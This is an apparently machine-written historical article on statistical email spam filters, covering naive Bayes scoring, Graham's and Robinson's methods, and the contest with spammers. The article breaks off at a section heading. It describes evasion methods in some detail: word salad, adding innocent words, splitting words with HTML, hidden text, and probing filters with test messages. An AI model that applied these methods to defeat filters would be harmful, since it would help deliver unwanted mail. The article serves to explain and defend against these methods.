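# How spammers evaded statistical email filters, and how the study of adversarial classification began

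## Email spam and its filters before 2002

Email spam is mail sent in bulk to people who never asked for it, usually to sell them something. A spam filter is a program that separates spam from legitimate mail, which people in the field call ham. In 2002, filters that learn to tell the two apart by counting words in examples came into wide use, and spammers began to change their wording. This contest led to the study of adversarial classification, which is about how to sort things into classes when an opponent alters them to make the sorting fail. Spammers and filter writers had already been at odds for some years before 2002, with cruder tools.

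### Why spam pays

*Tightening the net*, a review of filtering methods by Carpinter and Hunt, traces spam back to a message sent in 1978 to users of Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet. Spam became a business once sending it cost almost nothing. In the late 1990s a bulk mailing service charged under $200 to send 100,000 messages, and in February 2002 Information Today reprinted an offer of 200 million addresses for $149. Carpinter and Hunt calculate that if one in 100,000 recipients on a list of that size buys a $50 product, the mailing makes 2,000 sales, and a spammer on a 25 percent commission (the low end of the range they report) earns $25,000.

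Even lower response rates could support a spammer. MIT Technology Review's *Depressing Spam Stat of the Day* (2003) reported an estimate by Andrew Leung, of the Canadian telecommunications company Telus, that a spammer could make a lucrative living from 50 responses per million messages. The programmer Paul Graham, in *Will Filters Kill Spam?*, put the low end of response rates at 15 per million. According to ClickZ's *Spam Economics*, Howard Carmack, known as the Buffalo Spammer, once sent 10 million messages for a herbal stimulant and made 36 sales, earning a $10 bounty on each. Carmack's figure comes from a single job, and the other two are estimates. Researchers measured sales per message only years later.

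A mailing is profitable when the response rate times the profit per sale exceeds the cost of sending one message. Carmack's job brought in $360, or 0.0036 cents per message. He would have lost nearly $20,000 at the mailing service's price of about 0.2 cents per message, so a job like that made sense only for someone who sent the mail himself, using the kind of software that cost a few hundred dollars and sent 250,000 messages an hour. Eric Allman, in *The Economics of Spam*, pointed out that recipients pay for the disk space and most of the bandwidth. Rao and Reiley (2012), in a paper also titled *The Economics of Spam*, later estimated that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants behind them took in about $200 million worldwide.

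A spammer can use the same arithmetic to decide how much to spend on getting past a filter. If a filter blocks nine tenths of the mailing that would have earned $25,000, getting past it could recover up to $22,500, and an afternoon's work on the wording is enough for all 200 million copies. In August 2002, a Slashdot commenter quoted a spammer's complaint that filters and blocklists had raised his operating costs by 1,000 percent in a year. The quotation is second-hand, but it is consistent with spammers having this incentive to spend more.

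Lost sales appeal is harder to make up for. A spammer's income depends on the share of messages that arrive multiplied by the share of readers who respond. If 5 percent of blunt pitches and 50 percent of bland rewrites get through, but readers are only a fifth as likely to answer a rewrite, the rewrites still earn twice as much (0.50 × 0.2 = 0.10, against 0.05). These numbers are invented, and nobody at the time knew the real ones. The weblog writer Cadenhead argued in 2002 that generic wording would cut response rates considerably. He was answering Jeremy Bowers, who was pessimistic about filters and doubted that the few people who respond to spam would be put off so easily. In *Better Bayesian Filtering*, Graham (2003) agreed with Cadenhead after receiving a spam that consisted of neutral text and a link. He reasoned that the response to such messages must be low, or everyone would be sending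 them.

### Rules, blocklists and signatures

Most filters of the late 1990s used hand-written rules, such as blocking any message that contained "Viagra", "FREE Offer" or "unsubscribe". Spammers switched to "V1agra", "FREEE Offer" and "un$ubscribe", according to MCP Magazine's *Understanding Bayesian Analysis*. The original words also appear in legitimate email, such as a drug company's. Better rule-based filters weighed many suspicious features together. SpamAssassin, an open-source filter that appeared in 2001, became the best known. But every site that installed such a filter ran much the same rules, and a spammer could download a copy and revise a message until it passed. By January 2003, Graham reports, a company called Assurance Systems would run customers' mail through SpamAssassin and tell them whether it would get through.

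A blocklist identifies spam by its sender rather than its text. When an unfamiliar mail server opens a connection, the receiving server looks up its address in a list of machines known to send or relay spam, and rejects the connection if it finds a match. This takes little computing power and stops a great deal of spam, but it also blocks legitimate mail from people who share a provider with a spammer. Spammers could also evade blocklists by changing addresses. In MIT Technology Review's *Spam Wars*, the keeper of one list said that they "change their network identities every couple of hours". Several people usually had to complain before an address was listed, and Carpinter and Hunt note that a spammer could send millions of messages in the meantime. If a list held senders' email addresses instead of machines, spammers could evade it by forging the "From" line.

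A signature filter computed a hash, a short number derived from the text, for each spam message that users reported, and blocked any later message with the same hash. Legitimate email almost never matched a stored hash, so these filters very rarely blocked it. Spammers could easily evade them by adding a different string of random characters to each copy, which gave each copy its own hash. Later versions tolerated small changes, but someone still had to receive and report a spam message before the filter could block it.

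Filters needed constant updating. In 1997, administrators at AT&T and Lucent spent between 4 and 20 hours a week updating theirs, and estimated that they blocked 60 to 80 percent of spam during the better half of a six-month study. Within a few months, after the administrators had cut back on updates and spammers had changed tactics, the filters performed considerably worse.

### The learned filters of 1998

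At the same workshop in 1998, two groups presented filters that learn from examples. Sahami, Dumais and colleagues (1998), in *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail*, objected that hand-written rules require an expert user, become outdated, and give only a yes or no with no degree of confidence. Their program instead learned from mail that a user had already sorted. It turned each message into a list of yes-or-no features, mostly whether a given word appears. It discarded words that occurred fewer than three times and kept the 500 features with the highest mutual information, a measure of how much a feature's presence or absence reveals about whether a message is spam. The candidate features also included about 35 phrases, such as "be over 21", and about 20 other properties, such as the sender's type of domain and the time of day.

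On a test set of 251 messages, the filter caught 94.3 percent of the spam using words alone, and 97.1 percent of what it blocked was spam. With phrases and other properties added, it caught 98.3 percent, and everything it blocked was spam. It did less well in a live trial, in which Sahami and colleagues trained it on one user's mail from the previous year and ran it on the 222 messages of the following week. It caught 36 of 45 spam messages and blocked 3 of 177 legitimate ones. Because one of the three was a spam that an acquaintance had forwarded and the other two were unimportant news stories, the researchers concluded that the system was ready for practical use, though the trial covered only one week of one person's mail.

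Patrick Pantel and Dekang Lin presented the other filter, SpamCop, which caught about 92 percent of spam with 1.16 percent false positives (legitimate messages classified as spam). Graham got far better results when he tried the same idea in 2002. He had not tried to reproduce their work, but he thought the difference was mainly that they ignored message headers. He also noted that they had trained their filter on only 160 spam and 466 legitimate messages.

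Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues observe in *An Evaluation of Naive Bayesian Anti-Spam Filtering* that a message is spam because it is mailed blindly to thousands of people, whatever it contains. Counting words can still identify spam because it happens to have its own topics and manner of writing. Sahami and colleagues found that junk mail almost never came from university addresses and mostly arrived at night. In 1998 spammers had little reason to hide such habits, some of which would be easy to change.

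### The naive Bayes score

Both programs used naive Bayes, a method that combines the evidence of each token as if tokens occurred independently within each class. A token is any unit the filter counts, usually a word but sometimes a piece of a header, a web address or HTML code. If x stands for the tokens of a message, Bayes' theorem gives the odds that the message is spam:

P(spam | x) / P(ham | x) = [P(spam) / P(ham)] × [P(x | spam) / P(x | ham)]

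Nobody can estimate P(x | spam) directly, because almost every message is a combination of words that has never occurred before. The independence assumption gets round this by making the probability of the whole message the product of the probabilities of its parts. Let pᵢ be the share of the training spam that contains token i, and qᵢ the share of the training ham. A token that is present multiplies the odds by pᵢ/qᵢ, and one that is absent multiplies them by (1 − pᵢ)/(1 − qᵢ). Taking logarithms turns the products into sums. It is then convenient to start from a message with no tokens at all and correct for each one that turns up:

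score = b + the sum of wᵢ over the tokens present

wᵢ = ln[pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)] − ln[qᵢ/(1 − qᵢ)]

b = ln[P(spam)/P(ham)] + the sum of ln[(1 − pᵢ)/(1 − qᵢ)] over all tokens

Each weight wᵢ is the token's log-odds in spam minus its log-odds in ham. The filter adds up the weights of the tokens in a message and classifies the message as spam if the total exceeds a threshold. Any filter that classifies messages this way is a linear filter, regardless of how its weights are set.

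Simpler versions leave absent tokens out and treat spam and ham as equally common. Then b is zero and wᵢ is just ln(pᵢ/qᵢ), which makes it easy to score a message by hand. Take the three words "quality prescription tomorrow", with the probabilities that Carpinter and Hunt use for illustration:

| Token | Probability of spam, given the token | Odds | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| quality | 0.85 | 5.67 | +1.73 |
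| prescription | 0.90 | 9.00 | +2.20 |
| tomorrow | 0.10 | 0.11 | −2.20 |

The score is 1.73, which corresponds to odds of 5.67 to 1 and a spam probability of 0.85. "Tomorrow" has exactly cancelled "prescription". If the message also contains "student" (probability 0.10, weight −2.20) and "james" (0.01, weight −4.60), the score falls to −5.06 and the probability to 0.006, although the offer is the same. Words that lower a message's spam score became known as good words.

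The independence assumption is false because words such as "special" and "offers" tend to appear together in spam. The filter counts them as two separate pieces of evidence, so its probabilities are too close to 0 or 1. Sahami and colleagues trusted the probabilities only for separating spam from legitimate mail.

### What each mistake costs

Where a filter should draw the line between spam and legitimate mail, or ham, depends on the harm each kind of mistake does. A false negative is a spam message that the filter classifies as ham, and the reader can delete it in a moment. A false positive may make him miss a letter he was waiting for, and he never learns that it came unless he searches the blocked mail, which uses up much of the time that the filter saved.

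Suppose a false positive is λ times as bad as a false negative. The expected harm is λ × P(ham | x) from blocking a message and P(spam | x) from delivering it, so the filter should block only when the odds of spam exceed λ. This is equivalent to a score above ln λ or a spam probability above λ/(1 + λ). Sahami and colleagues required a probability above 99.9 percent, which makes one lost legitimate message as bad as 999 delivered spams and puts the score threshold at 6.91. The three-word message above scores 1.73, so it is classified as spam when λ is 1 but as ham when λ is 9, which raises the threshold to 2.20.

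Androutsopoulos and colleagues measured the trade-off between catching spam and blocking legitimate mail on 481 spam messages mixed with 2,412 messages from a moderated linguistics mailing list. They chose three values of λ, the weight given to blocking a legitimate message relative to letting spam through, to fit different ways of handling blocked mail.

| Treatment of blocked mail | λ | Spam caught | Blocked mail that was spam |
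|---|---|---|---|
| Delete it | 999 | 63.05% | 100.00% |
| Ask the sender to resend, and count his trouble as a cost | 9 | 78.41% | 99.47% |
| Ask the sender to resend, and ignore his trouble | 1 | 82.78% | 99.49% |

The strictest setting let through more than a third of the spam, but it also used 300 words where the others used 100, so the threshold may not account for the whole difference. With λ at 999, losing one legitimate message counts for more than letting through all 481 spams, and the filter did better than no filter only when it used exactly 300 words and the full training collection. Androutsopoulos and colleagues concluded that it was not safe enough to use if blocked mail was deleted. Carpinter and Hunt object that no evidence supports 9 or 999 as the true ratio, which must depend on the message and on whether the user notices the mistake.

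The ratio also matters to spammers. If the threshold is cautious, they can get a message through by slightly lowering the spam probability that the filter assigns to it, without making it look like legitimate email.

### Evasion and poisoning

Evasion means changing a message so that an already trained filter lets it through, as "student" and "james" would have done above. Poisoning means sending messages that the filter will learn from, so that it learns the wrong weights. A 2004 post on the blog of CITP, Princeton's technology policy centre, described a possible poisoning attack. Spammers were already adding word salad, strings of unrelated, innocent-looking words, to their mail. If a large spammer scattered one chosen word through the salad, users who marked those messages as spam would train their own filters to block later mail containing that word.

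Attacks also differ in what the attacker can learn about the filter's decisions. In a passive attack, he sends messages without learning how the filter treated earlier ones. In an active attack, he sends test messages and uses the filter's responses to them. Each test message whose classification he can observe is a query. *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) lists some ways he can observe it: a bounce message, an error from the receiving server, or a web bug, which is a remote image that alerts the sender when it loads in the opened email. An attacker with a copy of the filter on his own machine can query it freely. Graham therefore favoured filters that each user trains on his own mail, since a spammer would then need a test mailing for every change of wording.

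Writers of the time called both evasion and poisoning "Bayesian poisoning". Graham-Cumming divided attacks by aim into type I, which try to get spam delivered, and type II, which try to cause false positives. Type I therefore includes both word salad that gets past a filter without altering it and mail that corrupts the filter's training so that later spam gets through. He also noticed that vendors' opinions on whether poisoning worked depended on what they sold. Postini and Cloudmark, whose products were not Bayesian, claimed that it worked, while Process Software, whose product was Bayesian, claimed that it had little if any success.

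## Statistical filters come into wide use, 2002 to 2004

Graham's essay *A Plan for Spam* (2002) made learned filters popular four years after they first appeared. It described a filter so simple that any programmer could copy it in an evening or two. Graham had first spent about six months writing rules by hand. At first this worked well, and searching for the word "click" caught 79.7 percent of his spam, with 1.2 percent false positives. But the last few percent were very hard to catch, and stricter rules blocked more legitimate mail. When he counted words instead, the program soon found signs he had never thought of, such as "ff0000", the HTML code for bright red, which indicated spam as strongly as any pornographic term. Brunton (2010), in *An Infinite Continuum of Spewage*, calls the essay one of the most influential documents of the anti-spam movement.

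### Graham's algorithm

The filter starts from two collections of mail, one of spam and one of ham. Graham had about 4,000 messages in each. It splits every message, including the headers and any HTML, into tokens. A token consists of letters, digits, dashes, apostrophes and dollar signs, and any other character ends it. The filter ignores capitalisation, HTML comments and tokens that contain only digits.

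Suppose a token occurs b times in the spam and g times in the ham, and the collections contain N_S and N_H messages. The filter gives the token a spam probability of

p = (b/N_S) / (b/N_S + 2g/N_H)

Graham's formula divides a token's count in each type of mail by the number of messages of that type, and caps each fraction at 1 because a token can occur several times in one message. Graham found by trial and error that doubling the count for legitimate mail was a good way to avoid false positives. If "cash" occurs 200 times in 1,000 spam messages and 3 times in 500 legitimate ones, its spam probability is 0.971 without the doubling and 0.943 with it.

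The filter then limits each probability to between 0.01 and 0.99, so that no single token can decide the classification. If b + 2g is less than 5, the filter has too little data to calculate a probability. It assigns 0.4 to such tokens and to any it has never seen, because Graham thought an unfamiliar word was probably fairly innocent.

When a new message arrives, the filter picks out the fifteen tokens whose probabilities lie furthest from 0.5 in either direction, and combines them:

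P = p₁p₂…p₁₅ / [p₁p₂…p₁₅ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₁₅)]

The filter classifies the message as spam if P exceeds 0.9. Graham thought the exact threshold hardly mattered, because few messages scored near the middle.

This is the naive Bayes score again, with a weight of ln[p/(1 − p)] for each token and a threshold of ln 9, or 2.20. The limits of 0.01 and 0.99 keep every weight between −4.60 and +4.60. Graham's filter differs from a true linear filter only in that it adds fifteen weights and ignores the rest.

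A short message might have three informative tokens, with spam probabilities of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.20. Their product is 0.1881, and the product of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.80 is 0.0004, so P is 0.1881/0.1885, or 0.998. If the spammer leaves the sales pitch unchanged but adds two words with a probability of 0.01 each, the two products become 0.0000188 and 0.000392. P drops to about 0.05, and the filter delivers the message.

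One spam got past Graham's filter this way by accident. It advertised a web hosting service and contained "perl", "python", "tcl" and "scripting", which were common in his mail because he was a programmer, and "morris", the name of a friend. The filter gave each of these words a spam probability of 0.01.

### Results on one man's mail

Graham reported that his filter missed fewer than 5 spam messages in 1,000 and had produced no false positives. He had checked about 4,000 legitimate messages, too few to rule out a true false positive rate of up to about 0.07 percent. By January 2003 he had counted five false positives in about 7,740 legitimate messages, or 0.06 percent, but he did not trust this figure because the sample was so small.

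Graham tested his filter only on his own mail, using statistics from that mail. He answered that the numbers were not misleading, because he was recommending that everyone do the same. That is a fair reply, but his results don't show whether other people's mail is as easy to separate from spam as a Lisp programmer's. The word "Lisp" occurred in much of his mail and in none of his spam, so it worked, he wrote, as "a kind of password". A mortgage broker's mail would be harder to separate, since much of it is about rates and loans, as spam often is.

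Graham's second version, which he presented in January 2003, kept capitals and exclamation marks and labelled tokens by where they occurred. "Free" now had a probability of 0.98 in a subject line and 0.65 in the body. The number of tokens grew from about 23,000 to about 187,000. In one month the filter let through 4 of about 1,750 spam messages, two of them because they used words common in Graham's mail. It also blocked three legitimate messages: two company newsletters he had never asked for, and a letter from someone in Egypt that resembled a Nigerian scam because it was entirely in capitals.

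In the same talk Graham tried to explain why his first version, which caught 99.5 percent of spam with less than 0.03 percent false positives, had done so much better than SpamCop, the 1998 filter by Pantel and Lin. Besides their small training set and their neglect of headers, he named three differences:

- They reduced words to their stems, so that "mailing" and "mailed" both became "mail", which threw information away.
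- They scored every token instead of the fifteen most telling. A long spam in which someone tells his life story before getting to the offer could therefore get through, and a spammer could imitate it by adding a big chunk of random text.
- They did nothing to bias the filter against false positives.

These were informed guesses, and Graham may have put too much weight on the headers. *Background Reading*, a page on the website of SpamBayes, a filter that grew out of his essay, reports that its developers later found they could build very good classifiers from message bodies alone or from headers alone, though using both worked best. So ignoring the headers is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

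### Was it Bayesian?

In *More on Bayesian Spam Filtering*, posted on Slashdot in September 2002, michaeld (2002) described an objection from Gary Robinson, an expert on collaborative filtering (predicting what one person will like from the tastes of others). Robinson saw nothing properly Bayesian in Graham's method. A Bayesian starts with a prior belief and revises it as data come in, but Graham's formula contains no prior estimate of how much mail is spam and uses fixed rules for words with little data.

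The programmer Tim Peters had already worked through the missing prior. In a message to the Python language's developers, Peters (2002) derived what naive Bayes gives when a message contains two tokens, X and Y. With S for spam and H for ham, the odds of spam are

[P(S | X) × P(S | Y) / P(S)] / [P(H | X) × P(H | Y) / P(H)]

Graham leaves out P(S) and P(H), the overall probabilities of spam and ham, which changes the result unless half of all mail is spam. Peters therefore advised people to train on equal amounts of spam and ham.

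The omission did less harm than the algebra suggests. Graham divided each count by the number of messages in its own collection, so his p is already the probability of spam if half of all mail is spam. Peters made this point himself in September, in an exchange that Robinson (2002) quoted on the SpamBayes mailing list, and expected the division to help people who had far more ham than spam to train on. Graham's formula is therefore naive Bayes with a prior of one half, apart from the doubling, the limits and the choice of fifteen tokens. He later explained that he chose this prior deliberately, because the share of spam in his mail changed too much from hour to hour for an average to be useful.

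Robinson's argument about rare words was stronger. He wrote that a fixed value of 0.4 handles words the filter has never seen, but doesn't help with words it has seen only a few times. Under Graham's rules, a word that had occurred four times in spam and never in legitimate mail still counted as slightly innocent, and a fifth occurrence raised its spam probability straight to 0.99.

### Robinson's smoothing

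Robinson, in *A Statistical Approach to the Spam Problem*, replaced these rules with a single formula:

f(w) = (s × x + n × p(w)) / (s + n)

Here p(w) is the spam probability of the word w, calculated without Graham's doubling or limits, and n is the number of training messages that contain w. The prior belief x is the probability assumed for a word with no data, and s is the strength of that belief. Robinson suggested starting with x = 0.5 and s = 1. A word that has occurred in one spam message and no ham then gets 0.75. It gets 0.95 after ten such messages and 0.9995 after a thousand.

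The formula comes from treating each message that contains w as the toss of a coin with an unknown bias. Robinson uses a beta distribution, a standard choice for an unknown probability, to describe the belief about the bias before any tosses. The value f(w) is the expected bias after n tosses.

Graham had the same problem. In his collection the token "dalco" had occurred 3 times and a token from a web address 1,223 times, both only in spam, and his old method gave both a spam probability of 0.99. He patched the method by giving 0.9999 to spam-only tokens that had occurred more than ten times and 0.9998 to the rest. If each occurrence was in a separate message, Robinson's formula would give the two tokens 0.875 and 0.9996, which better reflects how weak the evidence from three occurrences is.

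### The chi-square score and the "unsure" band

SpamBayes began with Graham's way of combining probabilities, and its developers found that it scored almost every message close to 0 (legitimate) or 1 (spam), including those it misclassified. If eight of a message's fifteen tokens have a probability of 0.99 and seven have 0.01, the evidence is nearly even, but seven pairs cancel out and the remaining token sets the score at 0.99. Replacing one spam word with a good word would lower the score to 0.01.

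Robinson first proposed combining the probabilities through geometric means, which do not pile up in this way. Peters (2002), in *First result from Gary Robinson's ideas*, tested the proposal on 20,000 legitimate messages and 13,750 spam messages. False positives rose from 4 to 5, and false negatives stayed at 28, but 17 of the 28 missed spam messages now scored between 0.4 and 0.6, where a person checking doubtful mail would find them. In other tests, however, the scores of legitimate mail and spam overlapped so much that the best cutoff was hard to find and varied from user to user.

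Robinson then suggested schemes based on the central limit theorem, which describes how averages of many random numbers behave. These gave each message one score for ham and another for spam, and could therefore leave it undecided, but they were troublesome to train. The developers dropped them after Robinson suggested yet another scheme, which Peters implemented in October 2002. It uses a method that the statistician R. A. Fisher devised for combining the results of independent tests. If n numbers are drawn at random between 0 and 1, then −2 times the sum of their logarithms follows a known distribution, the chi-square distribution with 2n degrees of freedom. One can therefore calculate how likely it is that chance alone would produce a sum as large as the one observed. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, who later attacked the filter's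 training, write the score as follows, where F is the cumulative chi-square distribution with 2n degrees of freedom:

H = 1 − F(−2 × the sum of ln f(w))

S = 1 − F(−2 × the sum of ln[1 − f(w)])

I = (1 + H − S) / 2

Many good words make H almost zero, because random numbers would rarely include so many small ones. Many spam words make S almost zero for the same reason. A typical spam therefore has S near 0 and H near 1, so I is close to 1, and a typical legitimate message has an I close to 0. A message with strong evidence of both kinds, such as a spam that someone forwards to a friend with comments, has H and S both near 0 and I about 0.5. By default, SpamBayes classifies a message as ham if I is at most 0.15, as spam if it is above 0.9, and as "unsure" in between.

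The examples above come out quite differently under this score, if the token probabilities stay the same:

| Message | Graham's P | Chi-square I |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.20 | 0.998 | 0.87 |
| The same, with two good words of 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Eight tokens of 0.99, seven of 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| Seven tokens of 0.99, eight of 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.50 |

SpamBayes would label all four "unsure", even the first, because three tokens are not much evidence. The two good words still lower the score greatly, but they no longer turn obvious spam into obvious ham.

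Peters (2003), in *How low can you go?*, reported that the new score turned the old method's "spectacular failures" into unsures. He also warned against reading the score as the probability that a message is spam, which it is not meant to be. People usually agreed that the unsure messages were hard to classify. A typical one was the first advertisement from a company that the user did business with, and a little training soon resolved such cases. However, Nelson and colleagues point out that someone still has to look at unsure mail, and that too much of it is almost as troublesome as misclassified mail.

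Robinson believed that his method also dealt better with words that tend to occur together, such as "sex" and "porn". Naive Bayes assumes that words occur independently, whereas in Fisher's calculation independence is part of a hypothesis that Robinson expected to reject. In tests on large collections, his score agreed with human judgment more consistently than naive Bayes did, but he admitted that nobody knew whether the way it handled related words was the reason.

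### The spread of the new filters

By December 2002 Graham had counted more than 30 statistical filters. Some owed nothing to his work. ifile and CRM114 had existed for years, and Apple and Microsoft had been working on the idea for some time. In an interview with ;login: (2004), a magazine for system administrators, he said that earlier Bayesian filters had worked so poorly that people concluded filtering was not viable. His own algorithm was simple enough for doubters to try themselves. When filter writers met at MIT in January 2003, the turnout nearly overwhelmed the conference, according to *Learning Spam*.

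Many of the new filters ran on the user's own computer. POPFile sat between the mail server and the mail program and sorted messages into "buckets". Coding Horror's *Some Plan(s) for Spam* reports that one user in 2004 got 95 percent accuracy within a day, 97 percent within a week and nearly 99 percent after two months. SpamSieve worked alongside mail programs, and its developer, Tsai (2002), reported more than 98 percent accuracy on his own spam. Nelson and colleagues report that SpamBayes, which used Robinson's formulas, eventually passed 700,000 downloads. Bogofilter, a fast C program started by Eric Raymond, adopted the same formulas.

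CRM114, by Bill Yerazunis, analyzed phrases as well as single words. In December 2002 Graham rated it 99.8 percent effective, ahead of his own filter at about 99.7 percent. A year later he rated both CRM114 and another filter, SpamProbe, at about 99.9 percent. DSPAM brought statistical filtering to mail servers. SpamAssassin kept its hand-written rules and added a Bayesian component, whose results counted as one more set of rules, so a spammer who defeated that component still had to get past the other rules.

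Among large companies, Apple and MSN already had statistical filters by December 2002, and AOL was said to be testing one. These filters mattered mainly because they could reach many people, most of whom would never install a spam filter themselves.

Developers and satisfied users each measured accuracy on their own mail, so their figures cannot be used to rank the filters. The figures do consistently show that a filter trained on one person's mail could catch well over 95 percent of the spam then being sent. But as Graham said in January 2003, spammers had not yet made a serious effort to fool statistical filters.

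### The argument from personal vocabulary

Graham argued in December 2002 that such an effort would fail. A spammer, he wrote, had only two ways past a statistical filter: using fewer bad words or more innocent ones. Padding a message with random words would not help, because a neutral word such as "onion" never ranks among the fifteen most telling tokens. The spammer would need words that are unusually common in the recipient's legitimate mail, such as the names of his friends and the jargon of his work. Those words differ from person to person, and a spammer cannot find out what they are. He would instead have to tone down the sales pitch, which would lose him customers.

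Some of Graham's contemporaries thought spammers could do that. Lawrence (2002), in *Anti-spam "killer app"?*, replied within days of the first essay that the method would only lead spammers to write messages that looked more like real mail. *Spam Filtering's Last Stand* gave the example of a message headed "Re: Re: the proposal" that recommended a web page in a couple of polite sentences. The message contained no words particular to any one recipient's mail, and it hardly needed them.

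Graham's data also weaken the claim that good words are personal. In his mail, "quite" had a spam probability of 0.03 and "various" 0.06, and "describe" did not occur in any of his 4,000 spam messages. These are common words that a spammer could guess. Adding "quite" and "various" to the three-token message that scored 0.998 lowers its score to 0.49, well below the threshold.

A typical spam of 2002 was harder to get past the filter. It contained more than fifteen tokens at 0.99, so "quite" and "various" would not have made the list, and only words at the 0.01 limit could have. A spammer would first have had to remove most of his bad words. In 2003, researchers began testing how many common words he would then need to add.

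The argument also assumes that every user has a personal filter, which depends on the user consistently marking spam. Graham suspected that the 15 people in a million who answered spam were the ones who would not bother to do this. The Slashdot discussion of Robinson's objection included a similar complaint, that filtering your own mail does not hurt spammers because you were never going to buy from them. Graham therefore urged AOL and Microsoft to start all their users on a filter trained on everyone's mail.

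A shared filter, trained by an email provider for all its users, would keep spam from the people most likely to respond to it, but it would also treat the same words as signs of legitimate mail for everyone. A spammer could then open an account with the provider, send himself test messages, and use whatever got through on millions of others. In August Graham had expected each user's statistics to grow away from the common starting point, but that happens only if users sort their own mail into spam and non-spam. Large providers did train shared filters. A private vocabulary mainly protected people who trained their own filters, and few of them were likely to buy anything from a spammer.

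## Disguising words with odd spellings and HTML

Spammers could disguise the words of a sales pitch instead of toning it down. Spam often came as HTML, the code used for web pages, which the recipient's email program turns into the text and pictures on the screen. The reader sees only this rendered message, but a filter works on the source, the characters that arrived. A spammer could split up "mortgage" in the source so that the word appeared whole only on the screen. Odd spellings had a similar effect, because people easily read "M0RTG4GE" but a program looking for "mortgage" doesn't find it.

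Graham-Cumming wrote the filter POPFile and read a lot of spam to improve it. In *The Spammer's Compendium*, a talk at the MIT conference, he described eleven tricks he had found (Graham-Cumming, 2003). He then kept a catalogue of them on a website with the same title, where the tricks had names such as "Invisible Ink" and "Hypertextus Interruptus".

### The main tricks

The simplest tricks needed no HTML: spammers replaced letters with digits ("V1DE0 T4PE") or accented characters ("eárn mõnéy"), or put spaces or punctuation between letters ("M O R T G A G E", "F*R*E*E"). A filter that splits text at spaces turns "M O R T G A G E" into eight single letters instead of one word.

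Spammers could use HTML to split a word without the reader noticing. Email programs don't display HTML comments, so `milli<!-- xe64 -->onaire` appears on the screen as "millionaire", but a filter that treats the comment as a gap counts "milli" and "onaire" as two separate words. An empty pair of tags, as in `milli<b></b>onaire`, has the same effect. By 2004 spammers were also splitting words with zero-width images.

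Spammers also added text that the filter would process but the recipient would not see. They did this to include good words, meaning words typical of legitimate email, often as word salad. *Novelty, Trends and Questions* (Graham-Cumming, 2004) describes an advertisement for Viagra followed by a note from "Mom" about last night's dinner, with the note in white letters on a white background. Another spammer put a whole news report about weapons inspections in Iraq inside a false HTML tag, which browsers skip because they don't recognise it.

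In the trick Graham-Cumming called "dastardly", the spammer cut his text into vertical strips and put each strip in its own table column, so the HTML source listed one strip from top to bottom before starting the next. In one diploma spam, a column contained "ipl", "niv" and "nd", pieces of words from three successive lines. The columns lined up on the screen, so the reader saw ordinary sentences.

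Spammers also encoded their content. In a web address, `o%62s%63ur%65` means "obscure". Some messages contained only a JavaScript program that wrote out the advertisement when the reader opened the email. Others used a standard feature that lets an email carry both plain-text and HTML versions of the same message. One spam had a passage about farm rents in the plain text and a mortgage offer in the HTML, which is the version most email programs display. Some spammers sent their text only as a picture.

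### Why disguises backfired

A disguised spelling works only until the filter has seen it in enough spam. Under Graham's 2002 rules, a word such as "cash" might have a spam probability of 0.943, and so a weight of +2.81. If a spammer writes "ca$h" instead, the filter treats it as an unfamiliar token, with a weight of −0.41. But after five occurrences, all in spam, the weight of "ca$h" rises to the maximum of +4.60. The disguised word then counts for more than the plain one, because "cash" sometimes occurs in legitimate mail and "ca$h" almost never does. MCP Magazine made the same point about "V1agra" in 2003.

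The spammer then needs a new spelling, and there are many. If he uses a different one in every message, the filter never collects enough examples of any of them, and the disguised words drop out of the score. The rest of the message still counts against him, including the headers and the web address. So does anything else the trick leaves in the source, such as HTML comments in the middle of words, which don't appear in ordinary email. Wittel and Wu argued in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters* (2004) that the simpler attacks mostly failed because most of the content they produce occurs only in spam.

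In his 2004 talk, Graham-Cumming said that about 80 percent of spam contained some trick, but that some spammers had realised the tricks made their messages easier to spot. He had predicted a year earlier that spam would become simpler, and he admitted that this was happening more slowly than he had expected.

### Undoing the disguise

The most direct defence is to render the message before splitting it into tokens, so that the filter counts roughly what the reader sees. POPFile did part of this by 2003. It removed HTML comments and rejoined the words around them, ignored tags that a browser would ignore, and compared the colour of text with its background. It also normalised characters, turning "F*R*E*E" into "free" and the different encodings of a web address into one standard form. It had no good defence against JavaScript. According to Computerworld's *Uh-oh*, a report on the 2003 talk,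 someone in the audience suggested blocking JavaScript.

Imitating an email program exactly is hard, because the filter has to reproduce the program's bugs as well. Microsoft's Internet Explorer, for example, accepted malformed colour codes. It treated invalid digits as zeros and shortened codes that were too long, so `#6db6ec49efd278cd0bc92d1e5e072d68` produced the same colour as `#6ecde0`. A spammer could hide text by using one code for the background and the other for the text, and a filter that checked only whether the codes matched would classify the text as visible.

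Programmers had to write each of these corrections by hand. In *Is your spam filter really adaptive?*, Zdziarski (2008) complained that machine learning had degenerated into a "cat and mouse game", which he and others thought they had escaped when statistical filters became popular. He proposed a parser (the part of a filter that splits a message into tokens) that would learn which way of splitting worked best.

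Normalising "V1agra" to "viagra" also discards the evidence that somebody disguised the word, unless the filter records the disguise as a separate feature. SpamAssassin had a test called INTERRUPTUS for words split by HTML. POPFile added pseudowords, artificial tokens that recorded, for example, that a spammy word had been disguised. Its naive Bayes classifier learned their weights as it did for any other token. Graham-Cumming reported that POPFile did poorly on spam at first, and that better parsing and pseudowords together raised its accuracy to over 99.8 percent without any change to the classifier.

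A filter can also count short sequences of characters instead of whole words. "Mortgage" contains five four-character sequences: "mort", "ortg", "rtga", "tgag" and "gage". Replacing the "o" with a zero changes two and leaves three intact, so the filter can still match part of the word. Putting asterisks between all the letters would destroy all five, although the filter could learn the pattern of asterisks.

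Virus Bulletin's *Fighting spam with data compression models* (2006) describes a more flexible version using a compression method called PPM. PPM predicts each character from the ones before it, and needs less space for text it predicts well. A filter can therefore train one model on spam and another on ham, and assign a new message to the class whose model compresses it better. If a character has never followed the preceding few, PPM tries a shorter context, and as a last resort it treats all characters as equally likely, so every spelling has some probability.

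### Recovering the intended word

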